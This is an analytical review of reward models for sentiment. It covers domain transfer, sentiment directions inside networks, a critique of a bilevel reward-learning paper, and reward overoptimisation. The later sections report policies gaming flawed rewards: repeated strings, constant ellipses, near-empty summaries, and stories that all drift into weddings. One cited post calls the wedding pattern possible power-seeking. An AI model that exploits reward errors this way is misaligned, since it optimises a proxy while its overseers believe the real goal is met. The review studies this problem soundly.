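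Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026), in *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*, tested adaptation on newer models. They froze each pretrained model, so its representations of text could not change, and trained a small network on top using Yelp and Amazon reviews. They compared ordinary training with three other methods: adversarial training, a method that matches the two domains' average features, and a contrastive method that pulls texts with the same label together.

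On sentences from film reviews, no method or combination raised the macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for positive and negative texts) of any of the four models by more than 0.003, and some lowered it by up to 0.028. The models were three sizes of Qwen3 embedding model and FinBERT, a version of BERT with extra training on financial text. The Qwen3 models already scored between 0.88 and 0.93 without adaptation.

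The results on financial news were much less consistent. Adaptation raised the smallest Qwen3 model's score from 0.309 to 0.637, while adversarial training lowered FinBERT's from 0.902 to 0.796. Tran and colleagues suggest that matching domains helps a model that has learned little about the new domain and harms one that has already learned it well. This is plausible, but the financial test had only 93 sentences and most of the runs used a single seed. The largest Qwen3 model averaged 0.421 without adaptation and scored 0.944 when the researchers adapted it to film reviews first and financial news second, so the order of training mattered more than any of the methods. The study also tests RoBERTa, but only with all the methods applied, so it can't show whether they helped that model.

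Crediting pretraining for these results has a further problem. A large model's pretraining data may include public test sets, so a domain that is new in the last stage of training may not be new to the model. Tran and colleagues raise this worry about their own tests, and it applies at least as much to Amazon reviews that have been online since 2007.

### Sentiment inside the network

Pretrained models may transfer well because they already compute something like sentiment, which a classifier or reward model only has to find. The first well-known evidence came from *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, in which Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever at OpenAI trained a recurrent network in 2017 to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without sentiment labels. One of the network's 4,096 units tracked whether the review was favourable, and it also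 worked on film reviews. With a cut-off fitted on labelled examples, that unit alone classified 92.3% of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.9% for all the units together.

A unit can correlate with sentiment without affecting what the network does, so the OpenAI researchers set the unit's value by hand while the network was writing. The network wrote favourable reviews when they held the unit at a high positive value and complaints when they held it at a negative one.

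Modern language models usually spread a concept across many units. A model's internal state at each word is a long list of numbers, and researchers look for a *direction*, a weighted combination of those numbers that gives one score for the concept. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges and colleagues found such a direction for sentiment. Removing it from a model that was classifying film-review sentences eliminated 76% of the model's accuracy above chance. Removing it only at commas caused nearly half of that loss, which suggests that the model collects a phrase's sentiment at the punctuation after it.

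Khan and colleagues computed directions for eight emotions, such as joy and anger, from a separate set of labelled texts. They computed a sentiment direction by subtracting the average internal state for negative texts from the average for positive ones. The space spanned by the emotion directions contained between 41% and 67% of the sentiment direction's squared length, while random spaces of the same dimension contained about 1% or less.

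The team then changed the models' internal states. In the larger model, moving the state along the sentiment direction by 5% of its length changed the log odds of answering "positive" on film-review sentences by 2.3, about a tenfold change in the odds. The most effective of 50 random directions changed the log odds by less than 0.5. Removing the whole emotion space cut accuracy on tweets from about 87% to 78% in both models.

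That last figure overstates how much the models depend on the emotion space, because removing it changed their internal states far more than removing a random space did. When Khan and colleagues scaled the two changes to the same size, the extra loss on tweets shrank to 2.4 points for the smaller model and 1.1 for the larger. On film-review sentences it was under 0.7 points and could have been chance, so the models evidently have other ways to reach the same answer.

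Together these experiments are decent evidence that pretraining accounts for much of the transfer. It has already placed "page-turner" and "sturdy" on the same side of a common scale, so a reward model trained on book reviews may need to learn little more than that the judge prefers the positive end. A common scale would also explain how UDALM could classify kitchen reviews well while representing them quite differently from book reviews, provided the two differ mostly in directions unrelated to sentiment. But training doesn't force a reward model to use this scale. If positive book reviews in the training data mention plots more often than negative ones, the reward model may learn to reward mentions of plots.

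### From old reviews to new text

Classifying reviews differs from comparing two continuations, so transfer can look worse or better for a classifier than it would for a reward model. A classifier needs a cut-off between positive and negative, and in a new domain all its scores may shift up or down together. This may have happened to the smallest Qwen3 model on financial news, where its unadapted score of 0.309 is close to the 0.28 it would have got by calling every sentence negative. A reward model has no cut-off, so such a shift wouldn't affect its rankings.

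On the other hand, the Amazon set contains only clearly positive or negative reviews. He et al. criticise removing neutral reviews, because it leaves only the easy cases and nobody could do it in a new domain without labels. The set's even balance of positive and negative reviews is also artificial. In He et al.'s random sample of 6,000 book reviews, 4,824 were positive, 663 neutral and 513 negative. Two continuations of the same opening may differ no more than a four-star review does from a five-star one, and 90% accuracy on clear-cut reviews is little evidence of accuracy on such pairs. Experiments that train on preferences between reviews, which the next section covers, are closer to the real task.

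All these tests also use text whose writers were not trying to get a high score from the classifier. Suppose a reward model has learned from book reviews that "page-turner" deserves a very high score. Its accuracy on kitchen reviews won't suffer, because nobody describes a kettle that way. But a policy trained with this reward model to continue kitchen reviews would be rewarded for using the word. Ben-David and colleagues' bound still holds if the policy's output counts as the target domain, but estimating the divergence then requires samples of that output, which don't exist until training has begun.

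Sentiment is also unusually likely to transfer. A reviewer's verdict affects much of what comes next in a review, so tracking it helps a network predict the text, and OpenAI's network learned to do this without sentiment labels. Whether a summary is faithful to its source probably has less effect on ordinary text. A reward model for faithfulness may therefore have no existing representation to build on, and would then have to learn one from preference labels in a single domain.

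## Can a reward model be trained to work on a kind of review it has no labels for?

The most direct attempt is an experiment Jia published in 2024 at ECML PKDD, a European machine-learning conference. Jia trained on preference pairs for three kinds of Amazon review, but only on ordinary reviews for the fourth. The resulting policy correctly ranked 86% of the preference pairs for the fourth kind, more than any baseline. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the reward model itself generalised, because several other features of the experiment could have produced the result.

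An ordinary reward model learns to predict which text in a pair the judge prefers, and is later used to train a policy. Jia argues that this may be the wrong objective, since a reward model's purpose is to produce a good policy. The alternative has two nested loops. The inner loop trains a policy with the current reward model. The outer loop measures how well that policy ranks preference pairs, then changes the reward model so that the next policy will rank them better.

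### The inner loop: fine-tuning on weighted reviews

Jia starts from the formula for the best policy in the first section, but replaces the reference policy with μ, the distribution of real reviews in the domain:

π_opt(y|x) = μ(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x).

The worry behind this change is that a reference policy tuned mostly on book reviews would pull a policy for kitchen reviews back towards books. Nobody knows μ, but the domain's reviews are samples from it. The inner loop can therefore train the policy to imitate π_opt by minimising the average, over those reviews, of

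inner loss = −exp( r(x, y) / β ) × log π(y|x).

This is supervised fine-tuning with each review weighted by exp(r/β). With β = 1, a review with a reward of 1 has a weight of 2.7, and one with a reward of −1 has a weight of 0.37.

Under PPO, the reward model scores whatever the policy writes, so the policy can learn to write text that the reward model overrates. In this method, the reward model scores only the reviews in the fine-tuning data. If it overrates a review, the policy imitates that review too closely, but the policy is not rewarded for writing strings like "These These These". This probably makes the method safer, but it also means that the experiment gives almost no evidence about how well the reward model would handle policy shift.

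The reward model's task is also easier than it looks, because the policy can learn words like "sturdy" from the kitchen reviews themselves. The reward model only has to give more weight to the favourable reviews, which means telling them from unfavourable ones in a new domain. BERT did this correctly about 90% of the time using only source labels.

The inner loss leaves out Z(x). The original Amazon data have one review for each opening, so if μ is simply those reviews, Z(x) equals exp(r/β) for the one review with opening x. Dividing by it would give every review a weight of exactly 1, whatever its reward. The reward has an effect only because the loss omits Z(x), so that reviews with different openings are weighted against each other. With β = 1, adding 5 to every reward for one prompt makes that prompt's reviews count 148 times as much, whereas in ordinary RLHF it would change nothing.

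### The outer loop: changing the reward

The outer loss measures how well the tuned policy ranks a preference pair:

outer loss = −log σ( log π(preferred|x) − log π(rejected|x) ).

This loss has the same form as the usual loss for a reward model, with the policy's log-probabilities in place of rewards. The reward model affects it only through the policy's training. Each outer step goes as follows.

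1. Pick one of the source domains at random, for example books.
2. Reset the policy to its starting point and fine-tune it for D steps on book reviews, weighted by the current reward model. Jia tried values of D from 50 to 200.
3. Take a preference pair from the same domain and compute the outer loss.
4. Calculate how that loss would have changed if the reward model had weighted the reviews differently, and adjust the reward model to reduce it.

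In the held-out domain, the reward model stays fixed and only the inner loop runs, training the policy on that domain's reviews until it converges. This needs no preference labels, but it does need a lot of computation beforehand. On the sentiment task, the outer loss fell quickly for about 600 steps. At 50 to 200 policy updates per outer step, that is 30,000 to 120,000 updates.

Although the aim is transfer, no training step involves transferring from one domain to another. Training always matches book reviews with book pairs and DVD reviews with DVD pairs, so a reward model that had learned a separate rule for each source domain could do as well in training as one with a general rule. The only thing that encourages a general rule is that all the domains share one reward model, which is also true when an ordinary reward model is trained on the pooled pairs.

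*Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) uses the same two loops on reinforcement-learning benchmarks, where a program labels each pair using the true reward. Its outer loop compares stretches of the current policy's behaviour, so training can correct the reward model as that behaviour changes. Jia's pairs are fixed texts, so the reward model is never trained on the policy's own writing.

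### What the learned reward measures

The rule for changing the reward is easiest to see when the inner loop takes a single step on a single review. With learning rate α, the policy's parameters move from θ₀ to

θ₁ = θ₀ + α × exp( r / β ) × h,

where h is the gradient of the review's log-probability, the direction in which the parameters must move to make the review likelier. Let m be the gap log π(preferred) − log π(rejected) after this step, and let g be the gradient of m. By the chain rule,

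dm/dr = (α / β) × exp( r / β ) × (g · h).

The outer loss is −log σ(m), so its derivative with respect to r is −σ(−m) × dm/dr. Everything in that expression is positive except the minus sign and possibly g · h. Gradient descent therefore raises a review's reward when g · h is positive, which means that learning from the review makes the preferred text likelier relative to the rejected one. It lowers the reward when learning from the review has the opposite effect. (The general formula in Jia's paper lacks the minus sign. Taken literally it would reverse the rule, so this is presumably a misprint.)

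Suppose a policy has one parameter, θ, and writes praise with probability σ(θ) and a complaint otherwise. It starts at θ = 0, and the preference pair consists of praise (preferred) and a complaint (rejected). Then m equals θ and g is 1. h is 0.5 for a review that praises and −0.5 for one that complains. With α = 0.1, β = 1 and a current reward of 0, dm/dr is 0.05 for the praising review and −0.05 for the complaining one. Training therefore raises the praising review's reward and lowers the complaining one's, although nobody has labelled either review. With more inner steps, the formula adds up the contributions of all the reviews and includes the effect of each update on the later ones.

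So the "reward" is closer to an estimate of how useful a review is as training data than to a measure of how positive it is. The two usually go together, but the policy might learn less about ranking other reviews from a glowing review made up mostly of technical specifications than from a milder one in everyday words.

Researchers had already used the same rule to train classifiers on unreliable data. In *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (2018), a training example gains weight when its gradient agrees with the gradient on a separate validation set. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which looks one step ahead, while Jia's looks 50 to 200 steps ahead.

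In the 2018 method, each example has its own weight, which can't be used on new examples. *Improving Generalization via Meta-Learning on Hard Samples* (2024) instead computes the weight with a neural network that takes the example as input, as a reward model does. The paper treats the validation set as a "target for generalization". In Jia's method, preference pairs from the source domains are this target. The reward model learns which reviews help a policy rank book, DVD and electronics pairs, and the hope is that similar features mark the useful reviews of kitchen goods.

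The older methods often rescale the weights in each batch so that they add up to 1. *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (2026) does this, and its equations imply that an example gains weight only if it helps more than the batch's weighted average. Jia's weights don't have to add up to 1, so the reward model can reduce the outer loss by raising every reward at once, which just makes the inner loop learn faster. With β = 1, adding 1 to all rewards multiplies the inner learning rate by 2.7. Part of what the reward model learns may therefore be unrelated to sentiment.

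### The test on Amazon reviews

Jia used a leave-one-domain-out protocol, training on three of the four Amazon domains and testing on the fourth, once for each domain. Each domain had 1,000 reviews for fine-tuning, 500 preference pairs for training and another 500 for evaluation, so the reward model in each run was trained on 1,500 labelled pairs.

The Amazon data contain no preference pairs, so GPT-4 made them. It was instructed to take an opening from a real review, or invent one, and write a second review with the same opening. The new review had to be less positive if the original was positive, and less negative if the original was negative. GPT-4 then labelled which of the two was more positive, without input from people or a sentiment classifier.

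Jia built both the policy and the reward model from Flan-T5 XXL, an 11-billion-parameter language model trained to follow instructions. To save computation, Jia trained LoRA adapters (small sets of added weights) and an output layer, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The sample prompt in the paper explicitly tells the model to continue the review with a positive sentiment.

The three main baselines were supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on equally weighted source and target reviews, PPO with a reward model trained on the pooled pairs from the three source domains, and DPO trained directly on source-domain pairs.

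After training, Jia's policy ranked more than 90% of pairs correctly on the source domains and 86% on the held-out domain, where SFT, PPO and DPO all did worse. These figures come from the likelihood test, which compares log-probabilities per token.

Jia also used a RoBERTa-large sentiment classifier to score reviews that the policies wrote. The new method had the highest median reward in all four held-out domains at temperatures of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Each result averages three rounds of generation. However, rewards varied widely within every method, and the paper plots the comparison without stating how large the differences are.

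### The test on Reddit answers

The second task used Stanford's Human Preferences Dataset, which has about 385,000 pairs of comments answering questions on 18 Reddit forums, from cooking to legal advice. Older comments tend to collect more votes because more people see them. The preferred comment in each pair therefore always has the higher score and is no older than the other.

Jia divided the forums into six groups of three and held out each group in turn. Accuracy on held-out pairs was 0.75. GPT-4 also compared each policy's answers with the comments that Reddit users had preferred. The table averages the results over the 18 forums.

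| Method | GPT-4 preferred its answer |
|---|---|
| Flan-T5 XXL without fine-tuning | 18% |
| SFT | 52% |
| Outer loss applied directly to the policy | 54% |
| DPO | 57% |
| PPO, fine-tuned on source text only | 57% |
| PPO, fine-tuned on source and target text | 60% |
| Jia's method | 67% |

Jia's method did best on every forum, beating the next best method by 0.3 to 12.9 percentage points. This consistency is stronger evidence than an average alone, and the task is harder than sentiment.

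The baseline in the third row trained the policy directly on the outer loss and, according to Jia, even had preference labels from the held-out forums. It still finished 13 points behind the full method, and on philosophy it won only 34% of comparisons, against 47% for SFT. Rafailov and colleagues' unlikelihood training, which produced summaries full of "when", failed in a similar way. Using the ranking loss only to choose weights for human text seems to avoid that kind of damage, which is a point in favour of the design.

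The accuracy of 75% is surprisingly high. Stanford reports 72% to 73% for a three-billion-parameter Flan-T5 model trained on preference pairs from all 18 forums, and warns that accuracy will be poor when the training and test forums are unrelated. Jia's policy did slightly better on forums with no labelled pairs, using a reward model trained on about a twentieth as many pairs. The larger model may account for some of this result.

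Another possible reason is that some of the held-out labels were used to choose the fine-tuning text. For every forum, Jia uses as many fine-tuning examples as there are preference pairs in Stanford's training set (e.g. 31,450 for the academia forum). Each pair contains two comments, but a fine-tuning example needs only one, and the paper doesn't explain how it was chosen. If it was the preferred comment, Reddit users' votes had already selected the text the policy trained on in the held-out forums. SFT would also have benefited, so the ranking of the methods might not change, but the labels would not have been fully held out.

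GPT-4's verdicts also need some caution. It always saw the human comment first and the model's answer second, so any bias towards the second answer would inflate every win rate in the table. The paper prints only one comparison, about how far from the Sun a floating person would feel an Earth-like temperature. Jia's policy answered that this is impossible at any distance because the heat would overwhelm the body, which can't be right because the heat falls off with distance. GPT-4 still chose this answer over a human comment that gave a thermometer reading of 45 degrees Fahrenheit at the Earth's distance.

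### Only the labels were held out

The policy for kitchen reviews trained on 1,000 kitchen reviews. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) calls this set-up domain adaptation, and reserves "domain generalisation" for tests in which training uses nothing from the new domain. Adaptation is a sensible goal, since unlabelled reviews are free while preference labels cost money. But the result doesn't show that the reward model would help in a domain where researchers had no text. On Reddit, fine-tuning on target text improved PPO by about three points, even though the reward model stayed the same.

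Leaving out one domain at a time also keeps the most similar domain in the training data, such as DVDs when the test is on books. This may not matter much with a large pretrained model, since BERT classifiers lost little performance when transferred between very different domains, but the experiment never tried such a model.

### The 86% belongs to the policy

Jia doesn't report the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs, which would be the natural figure to give. The 86% is the accuracy of a policy after it has trained on target reviews. To judge the reward model, we need to know how much of that accuracy SFT reaches without a reward model, and the paper shows the baselines only as curves in a plot.

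The likelihood test also favours the new method. The outer loss trains the reward model to produce policies that pass nearly the same test, except that the loss uses total log-probabilities and the test divides them by length. PPO instead trains the policy for high reward, and DPO trains the ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference policy's, while the test uses only the policy's. DPO may also have been at a disadvantage in a new domain. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* found that, across five settings with a distribution shift, DPO's implicit reward was on average 3% less accurate than a separate reward model, and up to 7% less.

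The classifier that scored the generated reviews is a fairer measure because Jia trained it on reviews from all four domains, so it wasn't scoring text from outside its training domains. However, GPT-4 had labelled the preference pairs. If the classifier gives a policy low scores, the reward model may have transferred badly, or GPT-4 and the classifier may rate reviews differently. Using one classifier both to label the pairs and to score the generated reviews would have ruled out the second explanation.

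### Longer reviews may score higher

The paper includes one generated review from each of four methods. The reviews continue an opening that already calls Michael Crichton's *Sphere* "an excellent novel", and all four continuations praise the book. PPO's continuation has 55 words and ends by recommending the book to fans of science fiction and thrillers. The continuation from Jia's method has 118 words and calls the book a "masterpiece" and "an absolute must-read".

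A classifier may well become more confident with every sentence of praise. If each sentence tripled the odds that a review was positive, a six-sentence review would score 6.6 on a log-odds scale and a four-sentence review 4.4, even though every sentence was equally warm. One sample can't establish that the method generally produces longer reviews. But Jia reports neither average lengths nor a comparison at equal length, so the higher median reward could be partly or wholly due to length.

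An opening that is already positive also makes it hard to tell the methods apart. The negative openings that Cao and colleagues used are a much harder test.

Jia reports no KL divergences either, so the new method may have reached a higher reward by moving further from ordinary reviews. The formula includes μ to keep the policy close to real reviews, but none of the four printed samples reads much like something an Amazon customer would have written before 2007. No human rated the generated reviews, so there is no independent check on whether the reviews were happier or just more effusive.

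### How the checkpoint was chosen

Training produces many versions of a reward model, and Jia describes choosing the one with the "minimum PL accuracy on the evaluation sets", where PL accuracy is the share of pairs that the policy ranks correctly. Read literally, this would select the least accurate version. Jia probably means either the version with the lowest loss or the one with the highest accuracy on its weakest domain.

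It matters more whether "the evaluation sets" included the held-out domain's 500 pairs, because if they did, labels from that domain helped choose the reward model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this "oracle" selection and don't accept it as a valid way to compare methods. They describe two alternatives that use only source labels. Researchers can choose the version that does best on data set aside from the source domains, or hold out each source domain in turn and choose the settings that transfer best among them.

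With 500 pairs, an accuracy of 0.86 has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Picking the best of 20 equally good versions with independent errors would add about 3 points by luck. Versions from the same training run make many of the same mistakes, so luck would add less. But if the versions differ in how well they transfer, choosing with target labels would favour those that happen to suit the target, which could add more.

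Tuning may have been uneven as well. Jia used "development experiments" to choose the inner learning rate, β and D from 80 possible combinations, and took most other settings from earlier work. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned nine image classification methods equally, trying 20 random settings for each, and ran the whole study three times. Training on the pooled source domains did as well as the specialised methods, one of which used meta-learning. On pictures of household and office objects, it reached 67.5%, compared with 65.5% for the best earlier published result.

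The reward model that PPO used is the equivalent of pooled training in Jia's experiment. Results on images don't show that that model would catch up with more tuning, but they are a reason to want a second study before concluding that the two loops are better. Jia repeated the generation step three times but doesn't report repeating the training, so the variation between training runs is also unknown.

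### What the convergence theorem proves

Jia supports the method with a theorem about the outer loss. Averaged over K outer steps, the squared size of its gradient is at most

(a term that shrinks like 1/K) + (a term that shrinks like 1/β²) + τ.

A small gradient means that further small changes to the reward model would hardly reduce the loss. It doesn't mean that the loss is low, or that the reward model works in a new domain. The constant τ comes from the noise in gradients computed on individual samples, and it doesn't shrink with more steps or a larger β.

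The theorem assumes that the policy's loss on each text is strongly convex in its parameters, meaning the loss curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point. The losses of large neural networks like Flan-T5 don't have this property. The proof also wrongly treats exp(r/β) as exp(r)/exp(β). For r = 1 and β = 8, the first is 1.13 and the second is 0.0009. The theorem's constants and its upper limit on β are therefore wrong.

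Jia concludes from the 1/β² term that a larger β makes training converge better. But the paper's lemmas bound the squared gradient by a constant divided by β² even before training starts. As β grows, every weight exp(r/β) approaches 1, so changes to the reward model affect the policy less, and this alone shrinks the gradient. In the one-parameter example, dm/dr falls from 0.05 to about 0.006 when β rises from 1 to 8.

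Suppose half the reviews in the target domain are favourable, each with a reward of 1, and half are unfavourable, each with a reward of −1. The table gives the share of the training weight on the favourable reviews at each β Jia tried.

| β | Weight, favourable | Weight, unfavourable | Share on favourable reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.00005 | 100% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.37 | 88% |
| 2 | 1.65 | 0.61 | 73% |
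| 4 | 1.28 | 0.78 | 62% |
| 8 | 1.13 | 0.88 | 56% |

With these rewards, the method at β = 8 is nearly the same as SFT on the target reviews. Yet Jia found that ranking accuracy improved on both tasks as β increased. The learned rewards may have spread out enough to offset the larger β, since only r/β affects the weights. This would fit Jia's remark that the distribution of rewards becomes flatter at larger β. Otherwise, the reward model had little effect on the policy, and the advantage over SFT came from something else, such as the choice of checkpoint or a faster inner loop. The range of weights at β = 8 would help to show which explanation is right. Jia's statement that the weights approach a standard normal distribution can't be literally true, because exp(r/β) is always positive and half of a standard normal distribution is negative.

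### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The PPO baseline differs from Jia's method in both its reward model and how it trains the policy. A cleaner comparison would keep the weighted fine-tuning and take the rewards from an ordinary reward model trained on the pooled pairs. Both reward models should give the target reviews the same range of weights, so that neither has a faster inner loop. If the ordinary reward model did equally well, the outer loop would be unnecessary.

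An even simpler baseline would be to train a sentiment classifier on star ratings from the three source domains, use it to pick out the favourable reviews in the fourth, and fine-tune the policy on those. Classifiers already transfer well between these domains, so this might come close to 86% without any preference pairs. Jia's method would have to beat this baseline to show that preference learning helped.

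To test whether the reward model steers the policy at all, researchers could compute the learned weights for the target reviews, shuffle them randomly among those reviews and fine-tune again. Shuffling removes only the connection between a review's content and its weight, leaving the range of the weights and the average learning rate unchanged. If accuracy stayed near 86%, the reward model couldn't be the reason for that accuracy.

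These runs would be easier to interpret if the same classifier labelled the pairs and scored the generated reviews, and if researchers chose every checkpoint using only source domains. They should also report how many held-out pairs the reward model ranks correctly by itself, since this measures generalisation most directly. For the generated reviews, they could set the same length limit for all methods, start from neutral and negative openings, and compare rewards at equal KL.

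A harder test would train the reward model on book and DVD reviews and hold out both electronics and kitchen goods, so that neither held-out domain is similar to a training domain. Researchers could run it once with unlabelled reviews from the held-out domains and once without. In the second version, the policy would have to write kitchen reviews after training only on weighted book and DVD reviews, so it could not learn from real kitchen reviews how happy customers describe a kettle.

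## What does a policy do when its sentiment reward is slightly wrong?

A policy trained on a slightly wrong sentiment reward usually improves at first and then gets worse. Early in training, most changes that raise the learned score also make the text happier. Later, the easiest gains come from texts that the reward model overrates. As a result, the learned score keeps rising while the ground-truth reward falls, which researchers call *overoptimisation*.

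### How a rare mistake takes over

Suppose the reward model's score for a continuation is its true reward r plus an error e. In the formula for the best policy, the error multiplies the continuation's weight by exp(e/β). If the reward model overrates the continuation, this factor grows quickly as β falls and the policy moves further from the reference policy. As the first section explained, the worst errors tend to be on texts that the reference policy rarely writes.

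A fourth continuation of Pearl's police-station scene can illustrate this. The constable says sarcastically, "Oh, wonderful, marvellous, just what I needed". The reference policy gives this line a probability of 0.001, which lowers the warm greeting's probability from 0.200 to 0.199. The sarcastic line has a true reward of −1, but the reward model fails to detect the sarcasm and gives it 5. The model scores the other three continuations correctly.

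| β | Share of sarcastic line | KL (nats) | Average learned score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.1% | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 1.1% | 0.22 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 7.1% | 0.92 | 1.66 | 1.24 |
| 0.9 | 10.1% | 1.14 | 1.88 | 1.27 |
| 0.8 | 15.3% | 1.47 | 2.15 | 1.24 |
| 0.5 | 66.2% | 4.42 | 3.96 | −0.01 |

The average true reward reaches its turning point when the covariance between true reward and learned score, measured on the policy's own texts, is zero. This is because raising 1/β by a small amount δ multiplies each text's probability by about 1 + δ × (its score − the average score), which changes the average true reward by about δ times that covariance. In the example, the covariance is 1.28 under the reference policy, zero near β = 0.9 and −1.96 at β = 0.5. A test on the reference policy's texts measures only the first of these values.

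In a sentiment task, researchers can plot the classifier's score beside the learned one at every checkpoint, which makes the turning point visible.

### The shape of the curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, plotted both curves for general instructions by using a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the large model.

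The true reward rose and then fell. It followed d(a − b log d) for PPO and d(a − bd) for best-of-N sampling, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The best-of-N formula peaks at d = a/(2b). The team chose that formula using results up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then confirmed it up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

Random noise in the scores mostly lowers the constant a, which shrinks the gain in true reward but doesn't reverse it, as in Wen and colleagues' analysis. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to texts outside the reward model's training distribution, whose effect appears in the constant b. Larger reward models had a smaller b. True reward peaked at almost the same KL for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, so the larger policy didn't overoptimise sooner.

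Training without a separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the formula used for PPO to DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the true reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

There is less direct evidence from sentiment tasks. Lu and colleagues plotted the classifier's score against KL, but didn't plot a learned score alongside it. In Ziegler and colleagues' simulated-labeller experiment, the learned reward still worked nearly as well as the classifier at a KL of 8 nats. The turning point may come later for sentiment than for general instructions because sentiment is easier to learn, but these experiments don't show where it is.

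The true reward can also fall when a reward model only selects among finished samples. Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the learned score correct except among the top 5% of scores, where they reversed its relationship with the true reward. A batch of 14 samples has an even chance of including one of these top-scoring responses, and a batch of 50 has a 92% chance. From batches of about 50 samples, choosing at random with a well-tuned preference for high scores gave about 10% more true reward than always taking the highest score.

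### Where exploitable errors come from

In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) separated three causes of such errors. They treated Sudoku as a text task in which a model reads the first part of a grid and writes the remaining numbers, and a program can check every answer. For each cause, they planted a flaw in the reward model's training data and then trained a policy on the reward model's scores.

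| Cause | Planted flaw | Reward model's test accuracy | Valid grids from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise | 500 invalid grids in a million labelled valid, all ending in 7 | 99.3% | Under 15% |
| Coincidental pattern | Almost all invalid grids repeat a number in the last nine | 99.9% | About 7% early in training |
| Missing examples | Every training grid ends in 1 | 96.5% | Under 10% |

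After training in the label-noise experiment, about 85% of the policy's grids ended in 7. A model that imitated the same positive examples, including the mislabelled ones, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time. The reward model's high accuracy did not reveal the problem, as with the earlier reward model that ranked 96% of pairs correctly. The Sudoku results show what can happen rather than what usually happens, because the researchers chose the KL coefficient that gave the highest learned reward.

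Similar failures have appeared in real text. In one translation dataset, experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses as free of errors, so a translation model learned to put "..." in more than three quarters of its output. Another run overused the word "conduct", as in "able to conduct the evidence". A summariser trained on a faithfulness classifier wrote summaries of one or two tokens more than 90% of the time. An almost empty summary contains nothing false, and the classifier's training data had no summaries shorter than seven tokens.

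All three causes have plausible counterparts in sentiment. Labellers may mark sarcastic praise as positive, weddings may appear almost only in happy passages, and no reviewer writes strings like "These These These", which the fiction policy produced without a KL penalty. Researchers could plant any of these flaws in a set of reviews and measure how much KL the policy needs to exploit it.

### The wedding parties

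The best-known example of an overoptimised sentiment policy is anecdotal. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a November 2022 forum post by a researcher at the AI company Conjecture, retells an account by Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. OpenAI had accidentally trained a GPT policy too hard on a positive-sentiment reward model, and the policy's stories all ended up at a wedding party, whatever the prompt. The change of scene was usually smooth, but at least once the policy ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

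The post introduces the account with "something like this" and gives no samples, KL or reward curves. Christiano said that the team had tried only prompts from a fiction dataset and that, as far as he knew, OpenAI never investigated further. According to a correction in the post, its main subject, the model text-davinci-002, was apparently not trained with RLHF, although the author had assumed for months that it was. This doesn't affect the wedding story, but it is a reason to be cautious about second-hand accounts of training.

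A policy could plausibly learn to reach a wedding in every continuation, even with a KL penalty. If the reference policy reaches one in 1 of every 10,000 continuations, the KL divergence between the two policies can be as low as log 10,000 ≈ 9.2 nats, which is within the 10-nat target of the 2019 fiction experiment. The reward model only had to score weddings slightly above other happy events, since nothing in the reward favoured variety.

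The author suggests that the section break may be an early form of power-seeking, because it frees the policy from the constraints of the existing story. A simpler explanation is that a section break makes a wedding much easier to reach and adds little KL divergence, since novels contain section breaks. We can't tell from the anecdote which explanation is right.

The true reward also may not have fallen. Weddings are happy, and a good sentiment classifier might have scored these stories as highly as the reward model did. In that case, plotting the two scores together would not have shown the problem, but a measure of diversity would have.

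### Does the policy learn the reward it was given?

Even when the reward is correct, training may teach the policy something slightly different from it. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2024) looked for such differences inside three small models (Pythia-70m, Pythia-160m and GPT-Neo-125m) that they trained with PPO to continue film reviews.

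The reward came from VADER, a list of words that people had rated from −4 to +4. The reward for a text was the sum of its words' ratings divided by five, limited to between −10 and 10 because training collapsed without a limit. This rule is crude, since "great" adds 0.62 points even in "not great", but it gives every word an exact value to compare with what the model learned.

The team took activations (the network's internal numbers) from the five layers that training had changed most. They passed these through sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as a smaller set of active features. They compared sentences that differed in one word, such as "great", "okay" and "awful", and used the distance between the activations for "great" and "okay" to estimate how strongly the model had learned to value "great". Finally, they trained a linear *probe* to predict these distances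 from the features, with a minus sign for negative words, and compared its predictions with VADER's ratings.

| Model | Kendall's tau with VADER | p-value | Positive words with the right sign | Negative words with the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.042 | 0.26 | 81.4% | 92.2% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.093 | 0.014 | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.023 | 0.48 | 76.4% | 84.2% |

The paper calls the Pythia-160m correlation high, but a tau of 0.093 means the probe put only about 55% of word pairs in the right order. For GPT-Neo, the probe scored "precious" at −0.81, while VADER scores it at 2.7. The probe predicted signs much more accurately, but it had learned them from examples already sorted into positive and negative. Pretrained models also represent sentiment before any reward training, so the paper's baseline, a regression with random weights, can't show how much that training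 added. A better baseline would be the same probe on the original model.

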